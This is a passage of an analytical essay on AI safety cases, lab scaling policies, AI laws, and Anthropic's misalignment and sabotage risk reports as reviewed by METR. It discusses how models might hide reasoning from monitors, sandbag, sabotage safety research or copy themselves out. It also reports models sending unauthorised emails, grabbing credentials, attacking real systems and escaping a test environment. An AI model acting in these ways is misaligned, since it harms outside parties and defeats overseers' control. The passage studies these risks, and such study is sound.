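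Finding confidence figures for the components raises the problem of expert judgement again. Barrett and colleagues tried replacing the experts with language models in a Delphi exercise, in which participants give estimates, read one another's reasons and revise. The models put the chance that evaluators under pressure would choose biased tasks at 66%, and the chance that combined test scores would miss real capabilities at 68%. Ten repeat runs typically differed by only 4 to 7 percentage points, which shows that the procedure is repeatable, but repeat runs can share the same mistake. The models were also better calibrated than the public forecasting site Metaculus on a selected set of forecasting questions. This is more encouraging, but those questions had answers to check against.

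The most useful part of Barrett and colleagues' proposal, which needs no numbers, is to let the people who write a company's safety case argue as advocates and appoint opponents, inside and outside the company, to try to refute it. People who write a safety case for their own employer tend to look for evidence that supports it, for instance by choosing test tasks that happen to be hard for the model. Barrett and colleagues cite an outside review of a missile defence system that found a risk of accidental launch. One reviewer attributed the discovery partly to having no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe.

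## What lab policies and laws require a developer to show

No leading AI developer's safety policy sets a maximum probability of catastrophe, and neither do the laws of California, New York or the European Union. The policies call for a judgement that a model is safe enough, usually once it reaches some level of ability. The laws mostly require developers to publish such policies and follow them. Readers of a safety case therefore have to work out how much risk words like "significantly" and "acceptable" allow.

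### Anthropic's "strong argument"

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July, and Anthropic still listed it as current in early December. It describes four levels of ability and what a developer should be able to argue at each.

| Once models can | The developer should make a "strong argument" that |
|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons | Individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm |
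| Replace the few experts able to develop new weapons of this kind | Threat actors, including well-funded teams, will not become significantly more likely to cause such harm |
| Plausibly commit sabotage that raises the odds of a later global catastrophe | The models will not carry out such sabotage |
| Automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams | No user or company insider will become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm, and the models are unlikely to cause it on their own |

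The left-hand column lists capability thresholds, while applying the right-hand column requires judgement. "Significantly more likely" refers to marginal risk, but the policy gives no figure for it. One reader could call a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% significant because it doubles the risk, another could call it trivial, and both readings would fit the text. The sabotage standard sounds absolute because it requires an argument that models "will not" do something. No evidence could establish that with certainty, so in practice the standard depends on what counts as a strong argument. Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment, and would prefer outside bodies to decide which arguments are adequate.

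These standards are also recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to meet them if other developers do not. It expects to meet the standards continuously for the two lower thresholds, which cover weapons and sabotage, but does not guarantee it. For automated research, its own plan is a list of activities, such as logging all critical AI development, running ambitious security research and searching for weaknesses in its safeguards. A company could complete every item on that list and still lack a strong argument that catastrophe was unlikely.

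Anthropic explains the split as a collective action problem. If a careful developer stops and careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the careful one can no longer do safety research on leading models. The policy therefore commits Anthropic to delaying development and deployment only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build a comparably capable model, or strong evidence that all competitors who will soon build one have contained the risk. In the second case, Anthropic must match them. If a careless rival is close behind, the policy does not require a delay, although Anthropic says it would strongly consider one. The reasoning is coherent, but every developer can apply it to the others, and the safety standard they share gets worse if they do.

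The policy contains a partial check on this. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on what competitors are doing, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees, must also approve it. Anthropic also commits to acknowledging when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if its marginal risk is small.

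Anthropic publishes its risk analyses on different timetables for released and internal models. It issues a risk report every three to six months, and publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. For a model it uses only internally, it has 30 days to publish after determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones. The Responsible Scaling Officer approves the relevant development and deployment decisions, but outsiders may learn the reasoning only after staff have used the model for weeks.

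### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, rewritten in April 2025, has two capability thresholds. A model with "High" capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and one with "Critical" capability could open up new ones. OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it releases a High model, and for a Critical model it needs them during development too. The framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but it gives no probability below which the risk counts as sufficiently minimized. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board can reverse the decision.

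Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "critical capability levels", the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm in the main foreseeable ways. Of the three frameworks, only this one explicitly requires a "safety case" before release. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (Collman, Rogero and Brewer) quotes the February 2025 version, which allows general release only after "the appropriate corporate governance body" finds the safety case adequate. In September 2025 DeepMind extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly accelerate AI research. Again, people who work for the developer judge whether the safety case is adequate.

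### When a lab cannot rule a capability out

Tests often leave it unclear whether a model has crossed a threshold. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its stronger "ASL-3" protections. It had not determined that the model had crossed the threshold requiring them, but it could no longer clearly rule that out, as it had for every earlier model. In a trial where people drafted plans for acquiring biological weapons, those using only the internet scored 25% on average and those who also had Claude Opus 4 scored 63%. The protections included classifiers, which are separate models that screen conversations for dangerous content, and tighter security against theft. OpenAI took a similar precaution two months later when it treated its ChatGPT agent as High capability in biology.

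The decision followed from the policy's burden of proof. Since October 2024, Anthropic had required a positive case that a model was sufficiently far from a threshold. Suppose evaluators think there is a 30% chance that a model has crossed one. If the company waits for proof before adding safeguards, it will wrongly release the model without them three times in ten. If it instead adds safeguards unless it can rule the capability out, they will be unnecessary seven times in ten, resulting in some blocked requests and extra engineering. The second rule is plainly better when releasing a dangerous model without safeguards could contribute to mass death.

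But this approach depends on the stronger safeguards being ready. Anthropic had them for biological weapons risks in 2025. For automated AI research, Anthropic writes in its policy that an adequate argument would likely require security at about level 4 on a scale devised by RAND, a research institute. Level 4 is meant to withstand capable state attackers. This standard is among the policy's recommendations for the industry, not in Anthropic's own plan.

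In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross an earlier version of the threshold for automated research. It added that confidently ruling the threshold out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It also published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. This is a sensible compromise, because readers get the argument for safety whether or not the company is right about the threshold, although a report cannot block an attack the way a classifier can.

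### Rewriting thresholds as models approach them

In 2023, the first version of Anthropic's policy tied each capability level to a set of safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not implement the safeguards in time. Anthropic has since revised the policy eight times and published reasons for most of the changes.

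In October 2024 Anthropic downgraded its threshold for models that can copy themselves and survive unaided. Reaching it would now prompt further evaluation instead of stronger safeguards, because the company had come to think the ability did not require them. Anthropic also dropped a requirement for a fixed sixfold safety buffer between tested models and the threshold, saying the science of evaluation could not support a precise figure. It doubled the interval between full assessments to six months because teams had been rushing. Collman and colleagues point out that it also removed a commitment to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

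On 14 May 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude attacks by sophisticated insiders. It argued that the main biological danger came from large numbers of people getting past a model's safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal the model added little to that danger. The argument may be right, but the timing invites suspicion because Anthropic would soon have to meet the standard.

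The February 2026 rewrite went furthest. Anthropic had committed to bringing the absolute risk from its own models down to an acceptable level, and the rewrite replaced that commitment with the present split between company plans and industry recommendations. The reason for this change concerned what competitors might do, whereas the earlier reasons concerned how dangerous the models were.

The threshold for automated research has been the hardest to pin down. Anthropic now considers it met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly caused much of a doubling in the rate of progress. Doubling the rate means achieving two years' normal progress in one. If models normally improve by the equivalent of a ninefold increase in computing power each year, the threshold is

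9² = 81

or an 81-fold increase in a year, not an 18-fold one. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that doubling its researchers' productivity would not count, because twice the input need not produce twice the progress. In July it ruled out another case, in which AI keeps progress steady that would otherwise have slowed sharply. The threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and steady progress is not that. Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

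The July revision took effect one week before the date covered by the company's next risk report. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined that report with access to unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR used the private report's figures to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 times, against a threshold of two. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold.

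On 10 November Anthropic told investors, in a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress. Its policy allows this, which is reasonable because test scores show an acceleration only after the research behind it has happened. But Zinner notes that the forecasts are not public. On 9 November Anthropic had reported that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Some of the policy's strictest duties, including compulsory outside review of heavily redacted reports, apply to a *model* that crosses the threshold, so it is unclear whether they have begun. Anthropic says it is evaluating the implications.

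Developers learn more about a capability as they get close to it, and a threshold written in 2023 was partly a guess. They also have the most to lose from a threshold just before they cross it. One test of a new reason for changing the threshold is whether it would have been convincing when the threshold was still far away. The argument about productivity and progress passes this test because it was as true in 2023 as it is now. The argument about competitors would also pass, but then it is unclear why a company that could foresee competition promised to pause regardless of it.

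### A harm of what size, and how likely

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

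The figures of 50 people and $1 billion specify the size of the harm, but only the words "foreseeable and material" describe its probability. A full risk threshold needs both a size and a probability, as in the British limit for industrial accidents that kill 50 or more people. The table compares what the AI documents specify.

| Document | Size of harm | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Mainly existential threats or destabilised global systems | "Significantly more likely" |
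| OpenAI's framework | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | "Sufficiently" minimised |
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion | "Foreseeable and material" |
| EU Code of Practice | "Systemic" risks, with no casualty figure | "Acceptable" by the developer's own criteria |
| Draft federal bill | About 50 dead or injured, or $1 billion | "Could" cause |

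A threshold based only on size can put very different dangers in the same class. A 10% annual chance of an incident that kills 60 people means six expected deaths a year, while a one-in-a-million annual chance of killing everyone means about 8,200. Both harms exceed California's figure of 50, but a court would probably find the first risk material and might dismiss the second as remote. A model that caused a hundred separate incidents with 40 deaths each would not meet the threshold, because it applies to single incidents.

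"Catastrophic risk" can also mean different things in different documents. Anthropic's policy uses the term for the most severe harms and states that it is not adopting any statutory definition. For new biological weapons, it means events at least as bad as COVID-19, which killed at least seven million people, or 140,000 times California's figure. Readers therefore learn little about the risk of an incident with 100 deaths from a statement that catastrophic risk is "very low" in the policy's sense. Safety cases should say which definition they use.

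### What the laws demand

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, including from internal use, and to publish a justification when they materially change it. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but they do not have to prove that a model is safe. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* points out that a company can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. This gives lawyers a reason to keep frameworks vague, since a promise to act "as appropriate" is much harder to break than a promise to keep a risk below one in 100,000.

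New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it closer to California's law. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start in 2028. Auditors can check whether a company followed its framework, but a framework with few commitments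 will give them little to check.

The European Union comes closest to requiring a decision about acceptable risk. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they comply with its AI Act by signing a code of practice. For each systemic risk, signatories must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. They may add estimates of the risk itself. They must explain why a risk that meets these criteria is acceptable, and they must include a safety margin. They may continue developing, selling or using the model only if the risk meets the criteria. The developer writes the criteria but has to justify them to the EU's AI Office, which makes it harder to leave "acceptable" undefined.

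A draft federal bill would go further by letting a federal judge block a model. Politico obtained the confidential draft in October 2026, and an Anthropic spokesperson confirmed that it represented the company's proposals. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*, evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess developers and their models. Developers could pay the evaluators, provided this did not affect the evaluators' independence. Evaluators would have 72 hours to report any finding that a model could kill or injure 50 or more people, or cause $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or escape from its developer's control. The Commerce Department would then have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to block the model, and no other federal agency could suspend it.

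TechSpot mocks the size limit for apparently tolerating 49 deaths, but the lack of a probability threshold is a bigger problem. Read literally, "could cause" covers every capable model, because no evidence can show that the probability is zero. A judge would have to choose a threshold, and two judges might choose figures that differ by a factor of a thousand.

In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive called for a wider law, with compulsory risk assessments, audits, evaluators embedded in companies, and limits on the speed of AI progress. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that "we can never reduce risks to precisely zero" but that the right choices can make them very small. A law based on that view would still have to specify how small the risks must be.

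### The dispute over standards without numbers

Developers have reasonable grounds for avoiding numerical risk limits. Estimates of AI risk can differ by many orders of magnitude, so a company that promised to stay below one in a million could probably find an assessor who agreed that it had. Fixed tests and lists of safeguards go out of date quickly. Anthropic found that its best tests changed too often for its board to approve them in advance, and that listing the controls needed for future models was too rigid. If a policy instead requires a convincing argument for safety, developers can account for new evidence and new kinds of danger without rewriting the policy.

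Collman and colleagues, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) but in their own names, think this flexibility hides unreasonable confidence. They reviewed five companies' frameworks from 2023 to early 2025. The frameworks listed foreseeable dangers and promised to guard against each, but none estimated the total risk, which includes dangers nobody had thought of. Claiming to have addressed all known pathways is much weaker than claiming to have addressed all the important ones.

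Collman and colleagues also object to how the companies write about their own tests. DeepMind described safeguards for models that "pose risks of severe harm", but it could only mean models that it *assesses* to pose them. A test shows only the least that a model can do, so a model could pose such risks without being assessed to. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic promised a compelling case that the dangers it left unevaluated were not substantial. In the same document, it set aside highly persuasive AI because it did not yet understand it well enough. Collman and colleagues reply that a company cannot show that a danger is small by saying that it does not understand it.

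They want developers to publish probabilities for known and unknown pathways, before and after safeguards, and to revise them as they learn. Even a guess would give others something to criticize. They also believe that anyone who builds superintelligence with today's understanding will most likely cause a disaster, so they expect the work to stop once developers publish honest numbers. Their point about unlisted dangers is the strongest part of the essay, and a reader can accept it without sharing that belief. It also applies to Anthropic's current policy, which requires reports to explain how the company chose which threats to cover but not to estimate the risk from the others.

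*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored 12 companies' frameworks in December 2025 against 65 criteria drawn largely from older industries. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and most scored near zero on looking for previously unknown risks. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on each criterion would have scored 54%, which means much of the shortfall was not due to immature science.

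These scores, which predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, measure what companies have promised in writing. A careless company that copies good language could therefore outscore a careful one with a short document. The assessors' best argument for numbers is that outsiders can see when a company weakens a stated tolerance. That holds regardless of the scores, and even if the numbers are inaccurate. If Anthropic had written "one in 100,000" in 2023, its changes since then would have been much easier to judge.

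Developers should therefore provide both a written argument for safety, which sets out their reasoning, and the highest probability of catastrophe that they think the argument supports. A wide range would be an honest answer, and more useful than "low".

### Limits on capability itself

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a standard that would avoid estimating risk. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for industry-wide limits on AI development (Stanciuc 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A week later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Its two principles are that there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and that passing each capability threshold should require "demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place" (quoted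 in Downes 2026, *People must remain in control of the future*).

The suggested measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the words that actually come next in a passage the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its average loss is

*L* = −(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

and its perplexity is e^*L*. A model that gives every correct word a one in eight chance has a perplexity of 8, and a better model has a lower figure. Unlike the probability of a catastrophe, a developer can measure this precisely.

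Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the first limit in OpenAI's proposal would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. OpenAI argues that companies must share limits so that cautious ones do not fall behind. It says it lost ground in September, when it paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped a restricted test environment. But Downes calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits, and it does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

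Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). The company published its own loss figures there and offered to work on shared measures. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but says a limit based on it has drawbacks that a complete set of rules would have to mitigate. Developers measure loss after pretraining, when a model has learned to predict text, but before the reinforcement learning that teaches it to solve scientific problems and write code. Loss therefore misses much of what makes a model capable, and a limit on it could push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

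This gap is a serious problem for using perplexity in a safety case, because two models with the same perplexity could differ greatly in their ability to plan a cyberattack. A limit on perplexity therefore does not limit the risk unless somebody can show how perplexity and the risk are related. Developers could still use the limit as a signal to examine a model more closely. The second principle still requires somebody to decide when safeguards are "sufficient".

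Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November so that safety and security could keep up with development. Anthropic's own policy did not clearly require this. The pause covers general release, so it does not by itself limit the risks from models that the company uses internally.

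## How labs have written up a risk they do not call zero

Anthropic's policy calls for a "strong argument" but does not set a probability that the argument must support. Since October 2025 the company has published several such arguments about misalignment, in which a model acts, of its own accord, in ways its developer would reject. It rated the risk of a resulting catastrophe "very low" until August 2026, when it changed the rating to "low". It has not attached a probability to either rating.

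### The pilot report on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic wrote its first sabotage risk report as practice, after deciding that Claude Opus 4 was not capable enough to require one. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) covers "sabotage risk", the risk that a model acting on its own contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. For example, a model might spoil safety research so that nobody notices the dangers of its successor.

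The argument rested on three claims. The first was that Opus 4 was unreliable on complex tasks, especially those needing more than tens of minutes of independent work. It still made mistakes in two-digit arithmetic and called software functions that did not exist. The second was that it could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks, even when told to. The SHADE-Arena test requires a model to finish a harmless task while secretly carrying out a harmful one. When Opus 4 reasoned in writing first, it could not keep the harmful task out of that reasoning. The third was that it probably had no dangerous goals that persisted from one conversation to the next, though it might still misbehave in rare, isolated situations.

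Anthropic (2025) then applied these claims to nine pathways and concluded that the risk was "very low but not negligible". The evidence was strongly reassuring about plans that needed long and careful execution, but less so about one-off actions. Anthropic was least able to rule out a model leaking company secrets to harm its developer, which was also the pathway furthest from a catastrophe.

Anthropic gave no probability because it did not think it understood the pathways well enough to agree on a precise estimate. That is a fair reason not to publish a single figure, but it does not rule out publishing a bound.

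Much of this was an inability argument, which Anthropic expected to stop holding. The company warned that models in the relatively near future might be able to deliberately undermine many of its assessments and safeguards.

### METR's objections to the pilot

For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR saw the unredacted report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review and other unpublished material, and interviewed staff. METR agreed with the report's conclusion and with Anthropic's assessment of all nine pathways. An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. After Anthropic's revisions, three significant and nine minor issues remained.

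METR mainly disagreed with the claim that Opus 4 could not hide its reasoning. Anthropic had not specified which tasks were complex enough for the claim to apply. METR thought simple reasoning, such as recognising a test or favouring a hidden goal, might not need to be written out. A model could then be misaligned by something like instinct, and evaluators reading its reasoning would miss it. Anthropic had also disclosed that its training probably discouraged the model from revealing harmful information in its written reasoning. METR still considered hidden misalignment of this kind unlikely, given the model's limited abilities and experience with earlier models.

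Some of METR's smaller objections are useful to anyone judging a safety case. Anthropic had counted the model's susceptibility to jailbreaks (prompts that get past its refusals) as evidence that it was unreliable on complex tasks. METR replied that being easy to trick is almost no evidence of how competent a model is. Anthropic had also argued that a misaligned model would gain little by pretending to be weak, because people would then give it less to do. METR pointed out that such a model might still do so to mislead researchers about the trend while it waited for a better opportunity.

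METR also asked Anthropic to identify its critical evidence, meaning the evidence that would change the conclusion if it were wrong. This is METR's best suggestion, because a long report can contain a lot of evidence that doesn't affect the conclusion.

### Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview

Anthropic's February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 ordered the argument differently from the pilot. It began with reasons to expect little misalignment: experience with earlier models, the behaviour that training rewards, and researchers' difficulty in deliberately producing subtly misaligned models. It then presented an alignment assessment that had found no dangerous, coherent goals, and finally argued that the model was not able to undermine that assessment. The pilot had used weak abilities as direct evidence against sabotage, and the new report also needed them to show that the model had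 not fooled its assessors.

Anthropic again concluded that the risk was "very low but not negligible", according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*. The company disclosed that Opus 4.6 had occasionally sent unauthorised emails to complete tasks and had been aggressive in acquiring login credentials during internal use. It attributed this behaviour to the model trying too hard to finish its task.

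METR (2026) put more than two dozen questions to Anthropic about the report and agreed with its conclusion, partly because people had by then used the model for weeks without a major incident. How much this record shows depends on the kind of misbehaviour. If a model caused one visible incident a week on average, the chance of five clean weeks would be

e⁻⁵ ≈ 0.7%

so five clean weeks would nearly rule out such a model. If it caused one a year, the chance would be about 91%, and the record would show almost nothing. It shows even less about sabotage that does its damage later, since a model that had quietly spoiled a safety experiment would have the same clean record.

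The same month, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) extended the analysis to its other models and to other dangers, including the automation of research. METR was much less satisfied with this argument. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion that the catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 automating research was "very low". METR published an original and an updated review in May because it expected Anthropic to revise the public report, and it recommended that readers use the original (METR, 2026). This is good practice, because a review of only the corrected text would not show how good the argument was when the company was relying on it.

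Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) covered Claude Mythos Preview, a much more capable model that Anthropic had not made generally available. The evidence included checks on the training process and tests of whether the model could reason without writing its reasoning down, keep secrets, and act carefully and decisively. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Anthropic called the model its "best-aligned model" but also said it "likely poses the greatest alignment-related risk" of any model released so far. Anthropic explained this by comparing the model to a skilled mountain guide, who can lead climbers into more dangerous places than a novice can. If a model misbehaves half as often as its predecessor but does ten times as much damage each time, the expected damage is five times as high.

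Anthropic nevertheless kept the rating at "very low", so a reader who followed only the ratings would not have learned that the risk had probably increased.

Three days after publishing the update, Anthropic corrected its description of an exercise in which testers had attacked its monitoring of training, to say that they had attacked one key component rather than the whole system. The correction matters in a safety case because the system can fail even if that component works perfectly.

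### How the August report adds up the risk

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is 186 pages long and covers the period up to 15 July. Its chapter on misalignment deals mainly with Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model called Model 2, which was slightly more capable overall. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company did not intend to release Model 2.

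Anthropic listed eight pathways, which fall into four pairs:

| What the model would affect | Pathways |
|---|---|
| Safety research | Holding back effort across much of the work; undermining particular projects |
| Future models | Leaving hidden weaknesses in code; corrupting training data |
| Human control of the model | Copying itself out of the company; running inside the company without authorisation |
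| Other organisations | Undermining research at other AI developers; undermining decisions in major governments |

It then defined the total risk, *R*, as the expected catastrophic harm that safeguards would fail to prevent, and split it into three parts:

*R* = *R*(covered) + *R*(uncovered) + *R*(engineered)

Covered risk comes from misalignment that arises by itself during training and causes harm through one of the eight pathways. Uncovered risk comes from misalignment that also arises by itself but causes harm in some other way. Engineered risk comes from misalignment that a person or another AI model deliberately introduces.

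Most of the chapter concerns covered risk, which Anthropic further divides into known and unknown misalignment. Known misalignment is misalignment that Anthropic has reason to think its models have. Unknown misalignment can be pervasive, which would appear in a wide range of situations, or context-dependent, which would appear only under particular conditions. For each kind, the risk is the probability that the misalignment exists, multiplied by the expected harm if it does and by the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent.

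| Kind of misalignment | Probability that it exists | Harm if it exists | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, because Anthropic has seen examples | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | Not rated | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Low when combined with harm (Claim 4) | Included in Claim 4 | Low (Claim 5) |

Claim 1, which supports most of the others, is that the models probably lack strong covert capabilities. Claim 7 is that the eight pathways are sufficient, so the risk outside them is low. Claim 8 is that engineered risk is low.

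The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, calls this breakdown an accounting identity, true by definition and useful only if somebody can measure the terms. That is right, but the breakdown also makes gaps in the argument easier to find, such as the missing rating for the harm that pervasive misalignment would do.

Some invented numbers show why that rating matters. Measure harm as the chance of a catastrophe if nothing stops it. Suppose known misalignment certainly exists, has a one in 1,000 chance of leading to catastrophe, and gets past the safeguards one time in ten. It then contributes a risk of one in 10,000. Let context-dependent misalignment contribute the same. If pervasive misalignment has a 1% chance of existing, a 10% chance of leading to catastrophe and a 50% chance of getting past the safeguards, it contributes

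0.01 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.0005

and the covered risk is seven in 10,000. But if pervasive misalignment would certainly lead to catastrophe unless safeguards stopped it, the covered risk is 52 in 10,000, more than seven times as high. Anthropic's ratings are compatible with either figure.

### The claim that models cannot hide

Anthropic uses "covert capabilities" to mean a model's ability to deliberately undermine the oversight the company relies on to assess and control it. The evidence that its models lack these capabilities comes from tests in which the models did poorly at reasoning without writing it down, leaving things out of their written reasoning, disguising what they were doing and choosing when to act.

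Much of the report depends on this claim, because Anthropic often argues that it would have seen a certain kind of misalignment if it existed. That argument is sound only if the model cannot hide its misbehaviour, because otherwise seeing none is weak evidence that none exists. Anthropic accepts that many of the other claims would fail if this one were false, and the first limitation it lists is that its models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.

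Claim 3 shows how the dependence works. Anthropic offers four reasons for thinking that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely:

- Earlier, similar models did not show it.
- Models that researchers deliberately trained to misbehave did so in obvious ways.
- The training process was unlikely to produce it.
- The alignment assessment did not find it.

Each of these alone supports only the conclusion that the misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can support "very unlikely" to the extent that they are independent.

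Suppose that a badly misaligned model would have a one in five chance of passing the alignment assessment, and that the record of earlier models would look clean one time in five as well. Suppose the other two reasons would each mislead one time in two. If all four are independent, they would all mislead together one time in 100. But the assessment and the record of earlier models both assume that models cannot hide. If they can, only the other two reasons count, and the figure is one in four. With a 10% chance that they can hide, the overall figure is

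0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.25 ≈ 0.034

or about one in 29. A modest doubt about covert capabilities makes the combined evidence more than three times weaker.

thezvi thinks the claim is probably true for now but notes that the evidence comes from tests, where a model with strong covert capabilities might conceal them. This resembles METR's objection to the pilot. The August report also disclosed that training had again exposed models' written reasoning to grading. In the pilot, Anthropic had said it was moving away from this, so that it could rely more on what newer models wrote. A model that learns from graded reasoning may learn to leave out whatever the grader dislikes, so this disclosure weakens the evidence for the most important claim in the report.

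Claim 5 depends less on reading a model's thoughts. Anthropic argues that a misaligned model would need many attempts to cause most harm from internal use, that some of these would occur where the company monitors, and that staff would notice at least one and respond. If monitoring catches one attempt in ten, it has an 88% chance of catching at least one of 20 independent attempts. The argument is therefore fairly good for sustained campaigns but weak for harm that needs only one attempt, which was also the pilot's weak point.

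### Why "very low" became "low"

Anthropic changed the rating because of incidents in cybersecurity tests. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three tests that were supposed to be simulations. An outside firm had built the tests and mistakenly left them connected to the internet.

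Five days later, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had attacked real targets during one of the institute's tests. The institute had deliberately connected the model to the internet, and the model was running without its usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, describes the most serious action, an attempt to slip malicious code into an open-source project.

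None of this was close to a catastrophe, and released models have more safeguards. But a rate of 21% is far too high to dismiss as rare. Anthropic had not yet reviewed the institute's transcripts when it published its risk report on 14 August.

The company thought its formal argument probably still supported "very low" but raised the rating as a precaution. In a system card (a developer's report on a new model) the following month, Anthropic attributed the change to "increased uncertainty in light of recent incident disclosures". In effect, it added an allowance for argument failure because it trusted the same reasoning less. That was a sensible response to surprising evidence, but the explanation would have been more informative if Anthropic had said which claims the incidents had weakened and by how much.

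thezvi argues that the overall rating could never have been "very low". A sum of risks is at least as large as its largest term. If engineered risk is only "low", as Claim 8 puts it, the total cannot be lower than "low", however small the covered risk is. This seems right unless Anthropic was using the words loosely. thezvi would be inclined to call the risk "medium".

METR reviewed the misalignment chapter in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review. It made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions at Anthropic's request. Because Anthropic held a veto, however, readers cannot tell whether a more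 critical review would have been published. METR reviewed the chapter on automated research in November under better terms, which allowed it to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything.

That chapter contains one of the report's more useful numbers, and the misalignment chapter has nothing comparable. Anthropic tested whether its models could find the causes of problems that its researchers had already solved, excluding those that Mythos Preview could reliably diagnose. Model 2 succeeded on 62.8%, and Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would reach about 85%. The test may be a poor measure of research ability, but readers can see how far the model is from the threshold and notice if the company changes the threshold.

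### Failures that nobody noticed for months

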